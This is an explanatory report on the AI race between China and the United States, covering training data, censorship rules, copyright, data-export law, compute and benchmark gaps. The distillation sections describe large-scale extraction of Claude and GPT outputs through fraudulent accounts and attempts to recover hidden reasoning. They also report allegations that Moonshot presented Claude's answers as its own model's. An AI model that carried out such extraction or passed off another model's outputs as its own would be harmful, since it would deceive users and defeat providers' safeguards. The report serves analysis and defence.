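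Epoch AI estimates that AI developers everywhere could use up the world's high-quality public text within six years, according to The Next Web. New web pages are also less likely to have been written by people. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since late 2022, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Books and papers

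Books contain long, edited passages that are rare on the web. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Chinese developers have also used English books. DeepSeek reported using 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a library of mostly pirated copies, for an early vision model.

English has an advantage in research papers too, because scientists in most countries, including China, publish much of their best work in it. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the Chinese authorities to digitise historical archives, ancient manuscripts and scientific literature. Some publishers object to the use of their texts to train AI. Huaxia Publishing House recently printed a warning in a new translation that forbids it.

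### Conversations with chatbots

Users' conversations with a chatbot are useful in the later stages of training because they show the developer what people want from a model and where its answers fail. Only the company that runs the chatbot has these conversations. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier, according to CNNIC, but several companies share these users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million users a week, spread over many countries and languages.

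The volume of text that chatbots process can overstate how much there is to learn from. Chinese AI services handled more than 30 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), almost as many as in LongCat's whole training set. But models write many of those tokens themselves, and many others are repeats. During the busy afternoon that DeepSeek measured on Huawei's chips, less than 3% of prompt tokens were new to the system.

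### Police video and facial recognition

The best evidence that government data has helped Chinese AI companies comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which studies facial recognition companies that won contracts with Chinese police and other security agencies. A company that analyses a city's surveillance video for the police gets access to huge numbers of faces, filmed from many angles. It can then use the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

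Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them with about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also collected the companies' software registrations, which Chinese law requires, and sorted the products into commercial and government software.

Simply comparing companies with and without contracts would be misleading, because better companies win more contracts, and a contract also brings money and connections. The researchers therefore compared two groups that had both won security contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's district had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form, they calculated

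effect of data = (change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract)

with adjustments for permanent differences between companies and for trends that affected the whole industry.

Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not crowd out commercial work. Companies with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 additional commercial products in that time. A data-scarce contract would therefore also have brought most of the growth that followed a data-rich one.

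The two groups had similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and when they counted only companies whose first contract came from outside their home province. Political connections are therefore an unlikely explanation. The main weakness is that the researchers could not observe what data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras nearby. They also counted products, which is a rough measure of innovation, and their program assigned products to the right type of customer only about 72% of the time.

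There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. Street video contains almost no text. Police video was valuable because private companies had nothing similar, whereas a language model developer without government contracts can still use the web. Beraja and colleagues suggest maps and health records as the next most likely areas for a similar effect. Because their study compared Chinese companies with one another, it can't measure any advantage China has over other countries.

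China has become less open with government text. Its supreme court published 23 million rulings online in 2020 but 3 million in 2023, according to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), a repost of another outlet's article. The US government, by contrast, has no copyright in its employees' official writing, so any developer, including a Chinese one, can train on American court opinions and federal reports.

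### The National Data Administration's datasets

China's government is trying to increase the supply. The National Data Administration, an agency founded in 2023, promotes the creation and sale of datasets. By the end of June 2026, China had built about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). By August the total had passed 1,815 petabytes, according to Gulf Daily News (2026).

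Nearly all of this data must be video, images and sensor readings rather than text. At about 4 bytes per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes, so 1,815 petabytes would hold about 30,000 such sets. The official totals don't show how much of the data is original, how good it is or which companies can get it.

Raw data often needs labels before a model can learn from it. Workers mark the objects in an image, for instance, or rank several answers to a question. Seven Chinese cities run pilot labelling programmes. By the end of 2025 they had labelled more than 85 petabytes of data and helped develop 260 models, according to Xinhua's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025). Labelling Chinese text once cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as labelling English text because Chinese is more ambiguous and depends more on context, but Huanqiu reports that better tools have made the work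 easier.

The market for training data is still small. Total sales had reached nearly 4 billion yuan ($552 million) by mid-2025, according to TechNode, and about 80% of the trade went through a single exchange in Beijing.

### Data from factories and robots

Robots need recordings of physical actions, including movements and forces, and the web has few of these. China's large manufacturing sector could give it an advantage, because companies could record the work in many different factories. But most factory data belongs to individual companies, which may not want to reveal how they make things. Readings from one machine may also be of little use for another.

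Chinese officials treat this kind of data as scarce. In June 2026 the government adopted a plan to build datasets for manufacturing, energy, health care, robotics and other industries by 2028. *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), CSET's translation of the draft plan, describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that interacts with the physical world.

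The same month, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of data that developers were looking for. It begins with data for robots and models of the physical world. Developers wanted video of hands at work, filmed from the worker's point of view, and recordings from robot grippers that combine images, depth and force. One request was for labels that are 99% accurate. The list is evidence of a shortage. China may well collect such data faster than other countries, but no published comparison shows that it is ahead.

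### Censorship of training text

Chinese developers have to consider politics when they choose training text. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources and to uphold "core socialist values". The measures apply to services for the public in China, but not to research or models offered only abroad.

China issued a technical standard for checking the text in 2024 and made it a national standard in 2025. Before collecting from a source, a developer should examine a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Such material includes calls to overthrow the government or divide the country, as well as pornography and discrimination. Under the 2024 version, people must also check at least 4,000 random items from the finished training set, and at least 96% of them must pass.

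By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the Chinese part of mC4 would fail a 5% test and WuDao would pass easily. The comparison is rough, because they counted tokens and did not look for political content. But it suggests that some of the filtering the standard requires would be worth doing even if it were not required.

Chinese censorship can also affect foreign models trained on text from the Chinese web. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, more often adopting Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The paper attributes this to state media and censored platforms in the training data, and to mainland China having about 60 times Taiwan's population. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' answers.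 The models' weaker Chinese or later training could explain some of the difference.

State media make up a much smaller part of English training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured their share in the English part of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The state media of all countries together supplied about 0.4% of the pages from the 2013 and 2014 crawls and about 0.2% from the 2025 crawls. By mid-2025, government-controlled outlets accounted for 93% of the state media pages, up from about a third in early 2014. One possible reason is that independent public broadcasters have blocked crawlers, while governments want as many people as possible to read their own outlets.

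Censorship most clearly affects Chinese models' answers about politics and history. The evidence above does not show that it makes them worse at mathematics or programming. Text on those subjects contains little that a censor would remove.

### Copyright and privacy

China's measures forbid developers to infringe copyright, and Chinese copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers also need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. The technical standard requires services to let users opt out of training on what they type, through an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. The law leaves much to regulators and courts, so a Chinese developer can't be sure it is allowed to train on a book it has bought.

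In the United States the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 one federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had lawfully bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Another ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but warned that such training would often be illegal. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, almost three times the total value of China's trade in training data up to mid-2025. Courts have rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for copying a competitor's case summaries to build a legal search tool. That tool did not generate text, so the question is still open for chatbots.

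European rules are more explicit. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations may copy even when the owner objects. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. European data protection law also covers personal information that is already public. Regulators accept that a developer may have a "legitimate interest" in using it, but the developer must weigh that interest against people's rights and usually must let them object.

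European developers therefore have clearer rules than American developers, but also more obligations. An American company can take more risks, but may have to pay damages if it loses in court. Chinese developers perhaps have the least legal certainty about copyright, but they have not had to pay a sum on the scale of Anthropic's.

### Moving data across borders

China's rules on sending data abroad matter more to Chinese companies now that many of them train models in other countries. Under rules from 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment to export either "important data", the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000 people. Smaller transfers often need a standard contract or a certificate. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can download public English text there without moving it through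 China. But to train the same model on a large set of its Chinese users' conversations, it would probably have to get Beijing's approval or do that stage of training in China.

The US restricts data going the other way. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, bans the sale of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries, and restricts other deals that would give them access. The thresholds depend on the type of data:

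| Type of data | Number of Americans or devices above which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 |
| Names linked to other identifiers, such as device numbers | 100,000 |

The rule applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. It could hold back Chinese companies in medical AI, where patient records and genomes are valuable. But it doesn't cover information that is lawfully available to the public, so it doesn't stop Chinese developers from downloading English-language web pages.

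European law also limits exports of personal data to countries without equivalent protection. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could view European users' data and the company had not shown that Chinese law would protect it. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, therefore can't freely combine its data on users in Europe with its data on users in China.

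## Training on the outputs of other models

AI developers can also use models to produce training data. They call the result synthetic data. In distillation, one model trains on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

Chinese developers have a particular reason to distil American models, because training on those models' answers lets them benefit from computing power that an American company has already paid for. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. There is fairly good evidence that these companies collected many answers, but nobody has publicly shown how much of any Chinese model's ability came from those answers.

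### How models produce training data

To distil a model, a developer collects prompts, such as programming exercises, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. A program checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and discards those that fail. A weaker model, called the student, then trains on the remaining prompts and answers much as it trains on human-written text.

A student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning or from its judgements about which answers are better, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. Reasoning is especially valuable because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide their models' full reasoning and show users a summary.

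Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Developers can save the successful attempts and train other models on them.

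Both methods use computing power to produce training data, so a company with more chips can produce more data. Developers often combine the two. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers now mix generated data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

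AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Open-weight developers often let others distil their models too, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows anyone to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. American companies use Chinese open-weight models in their products. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

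### What a billion tokens of answers costs

Suppose a Chinese developer wants a billion tokens of answers to hard problems, made up of 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. It could generate them with its own large model. Assume that each chip writes 750 tokens a second, about a tenth of the speed that DeepSeek measured for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and that an hour of chip time costs $3. The job then takes

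1,000,000,000 ÷ (750 × 3,600) ≈ 370 chip-hours

and costs about $1,100. If an American company charges $25 per million tokens of output, the same number of tokens costs $25,000, before any charge for reading the prompts.

But the American model's answers are more likely to be right. If it solves half the problems, each correct answer costs 50 cents. Correct answers from the developer's own model cost the same if it solves just over 2% of the problems. On these assumptions, buying answers makes sense only for problems that the developer's own model almost never solves.

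This fits the view of the researcher Nathan Lambert, whose article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits as "very jagged". Distillation can bring large gains in an area where a developer has no training process of its own. Most distillation is more routine and uses a model to clean and refine existing data.

### The accusations

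*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. A year later OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

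In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). By September its count for Alibaba was far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives numbers for five. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in the period.

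| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

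The other two are SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi.

Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research, so not every exchange became training data. Even if every Alibaba exchange produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 trillion, about 4% of the text on which Meituan trained LongCat. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could generate that much in just over three weeks. Alibaba has many more chips, so if the allegation is true, it probably wanted better answers than its own models could give.

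On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Together the companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, the security news site CyberScoop reports. Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of a modern training set. A small amount of good data can matter a lot in the later stages of training, but the agencies' numbers don't show that the companies' strategy depends on distillation.

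OpenAI's most specific accusation concerns a much smaller campaign. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI detected 16,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July 2026, which the company says were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core group to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

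### Replies and evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by February, and Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times asked about Anthropic's in June. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told the newspaper that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

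The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to say whether Moonshot had distilled GPT models. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

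Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that some of Claude's output was in K3's training data. But such text also circulates online and in datasets that companies sell, so the finding doesn't show how Moonshot got it or how much it improved the model. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting Opus, a tier below Fable, so it doesn't settle the White House's claim either.

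Most of the evidence is the American companies' own records, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, they separately traced activity to Moonshot, and Anthropic gives dates, account numbers and details of what the companies did with the answers. Large-scale collection is therefore likely, though the exact totals are uncertain.

Anthropic has not named ByteDance among the companies it accuses. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

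### How much a student can learn

DeepSeek's R1 paper, from January 2025, compares a student model with its teacher. DeepSeek trained the student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the teacher, its much larger R1 model. It separately trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | Distilled Qwen | Qwen with reinforcement learning only |
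|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for this student model, and DeepSeek noted that it also took less computing power. But the student still scored lower than its teacher on all three tests, which covered the kinds of problem the student had trained on.

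Results outside the training tasks are less consistent. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge.

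Anthropic says distilled reasoning has wider effects. In its research, distillation helped student models with dangerous tasks in biology and hacking even when the training examples contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The two findings can both be true, because Gudibande and colleagues used much weaker student models and had no reasoning from a modern model to train them on.

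OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps in training a student model. It trained copies of one student on programming and defensive security tasks, giving some the teacher's exact reasoning and others only what a customer sees, including a summary. The copies given the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further reinforcement learning, they did better only with the most computing power tested for answering, and worse with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). A developer that can afford more reinforcement learning may therefore have little need for the hidden reasoning.

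Training on another model's outputs can even make a student model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes an experiment in which a student learned two modes, each labelled in the prompt. Its performance fell only in the mode associated with the other model's outputs. The student kept its general abilities but had learned habits that suited those outputs and hurt its results.

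Some of a student model's improvement may not depend on having a stronger teacher. According to the security company Penligent, the AI company CTGT found that a student trained with its own hints performed nearly as well as one taught by another model. This is a single experiment, reported second-hand.

A model trained on the outputs of other models can also overtake them if its developer adds enough training of its own. Anthropic warned in September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Yet Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public. If both statements are correct, Zhipu reached that level by using models other than Mythos, through its own training, or both.

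### The limits of synthetic data

Repeated training on synthetic text can damage a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new version on the output of the one before. The text got worse with every generation because rare words and facts appeared less often. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage. Developers normally add synthetic data to human text instead of replacing it, so the worst case is easy to avoid.

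The quality of the filter is a more practical limit. A program can check a calculation or a piece of code, but it can't judge whether an essay is insightful or a historical account is complete. Synthetic data is therefore most useful in mathematics and programming. It is a poor substitute for the missing Chinese writing about daily life and culture, since a model can't supply facts it never learned.

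Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips either. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers its developer can get and partly on the computing power available to train it. The developer also has to pre-train the student on trillions of tokens before a few billion tokens of good answers can improve it much.

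### What access restrictions have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences in the second half of 2026, mainly to protect hidden reasoning. Anthropic said in October that distillers were getting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In OpenAI's tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

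Anthropic's figure covers only its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that distillers may have moved to other companies' models. Zhipu had already done this on a small scale. After Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results from Fable, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026.

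The restrictions also affect ordinary customers. On several Anthropic models, software that edits earlier parts of a conversation may now have to discard Claude's reasoning, which can make later answers longer and more expensive, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic says its filters block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests.

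Customers can still save a model's ordinary answers when its reasoning is hidden. If OpenAI's experiment is a good guide, a model trained on those answers can make up much of the difference through reinforcement learning, but that takes computing power. The restrictions should therefore hinder the Chinese developers with the fewest chips most.

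## What the gap does to AI development

In most broad tests during 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. That is a small gap for a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. One reason is that a model's final training run takes only a small share of the computing power needed to develop it. A shortage of chips does more harm to experiments, reinforcement learning and services for users. Chinese companies expect the shortage to get worse now that the US requires licences for large-scale chip rental.

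### How long a training run takes

Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. LongCat trained on 35 trillion tokens. A model trained on the same number of tokens, but using 480 billion parameters for each token, would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times LongCat's total.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). At 40% utilisation, the run would take

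10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100e and could finish the same run in two and a half days. Training in an 8-bit format, as DeepSeek does, could roughly halve the time at Colossus 2, but Horinger's Ascend 910C chips can't process that format directly.

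In practice Horinger would probably need more than five weeks. At the 30% utilisation that Huawei has reported for its chips, the run would take 48 days. Cunningham also assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time, because of failures, restarts and communication delays. That would stretch the run to between two and four months.

Developers rarely devote a whole site to one training run. Horinger's chips are spread over several buildings and include two models, the Ascend 910B and 910C, which would have to work in sync. One slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Adding chips also brings diminishing gains, because each chip does less work before it has to exchange results with the rest. Owners also have other uses for their chips. SpaceX's AI division agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't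 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### What a developer with few chips gives up

Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's computing power, with experiments and the later stages of training using the rest. A programme built around a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy all of Horinger for at least six months at 40% utilisation, or Colossus 2 for about 12 days. A developer that has only a site like Horinger must train a smaller model, test fewer ideas or wait longer.

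Having fewer chips also limits reinforcement learning, because the model can make fewer attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, cutting the attempts from 100 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 10%. A developer with a tenth of the chips therefore has to train on easier problems or on fewer of them.

Post-training, the stages after the main training run, has grown quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026. The share for pre-training, the main run, fell from 67% to 7%. This change may help Chinese developers a little, because post-training consists largely of generating text, which Huawei's chips do relatively well.

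Serving users competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between the two in 2025, which left roughly 850,000 H100e for research by the end of the year. DeepSeek has far less computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that it had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 8,000 to 12,000 H100e depending on the chip model. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

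Cunningham estimates that those 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, but only 3 to 5 trillion if they ran the larger V4 Pro. Customers of DeepSeek's paid services use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the chips could meet that demand with the smaller model but might not with the larger one. Releasing a model's parameters reduces the demand on the developer's chips because other companies can run the model on their own, but the developer usually earns little from that.

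OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used more computing power at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies combined. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 600,000 to 700,000. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100e in total, including chips rented abroad. Chinese companies also need those chips to run recommendation systems and surveillance.

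### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability and two properties of the test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A test's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50% on it, and its slope is how sharply it separates models of similar capability. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives every model a capability score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

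By this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average through the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3. According to Epoch AI, the highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference amounted to about seven and a half months of progress.

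Several groups have since tested newer Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The blogger scaling01 used early test results to place Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported a separate index for hacking ability. The lags below are the time since American or closed models first reached the same level.

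| Estimate | Chinese model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | General ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability, on Epoch AI's scale | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Everyday usefulness, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |
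| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Results from the last months of 2026 differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals on a test called LiveBench, the smallest gap on record, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much wider gap. Ahmed also applies Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag to models in general, although that figure covers only hacking.

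When the leading AI models improve faster, followers can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed models by 8 points on Epoch AI's scale, equated to a lag of four months (Epoch AI, 2026). At the leaders' earlier pace of 14 points a year, the same gap would have been seven months.

The lag also looks longer if it is measured by when Chinese developers will match today's best models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would reach its level around March 2027. That lag of 11 months would be about twice that of Kimi K3. The projection assumed that recent trends would continue, and it came before the US restricted chip rental.

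### Why the tests disagree

Small percentage gaps often come from tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
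|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Developing hacking tools (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

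These models all get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, but their scores differ clearly on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on its questions. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3's scores on 35 tests, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or agentic work, and that none was a demanding test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, a test of that kind, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

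Tests based on users' preferences favour Chinese models more. K3 ranked first for web page design when it came out and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in a general ranking of written answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Such rankings are better evidence of what people like to use than of whether a model can solve the hardest problems.

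CAISI's tests have weaknesses too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has its own political agenda, and that it found a widening gap but Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady one. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers may get less out of those models. But it repeated two of Zhipu's own tests and got matching results, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

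Comparing released models can understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Scaling01 thinks that American companies were holding back their strongest models partly because of legal uncertainty, and that longer safety testing could add another month to the gap. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though they have fewer chips to train them on.

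China has an advantage on price. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, in five of seven tests. A customer who needs good results on routine work may therefore not notice any lag in Chinese models.

### The gap in revenue

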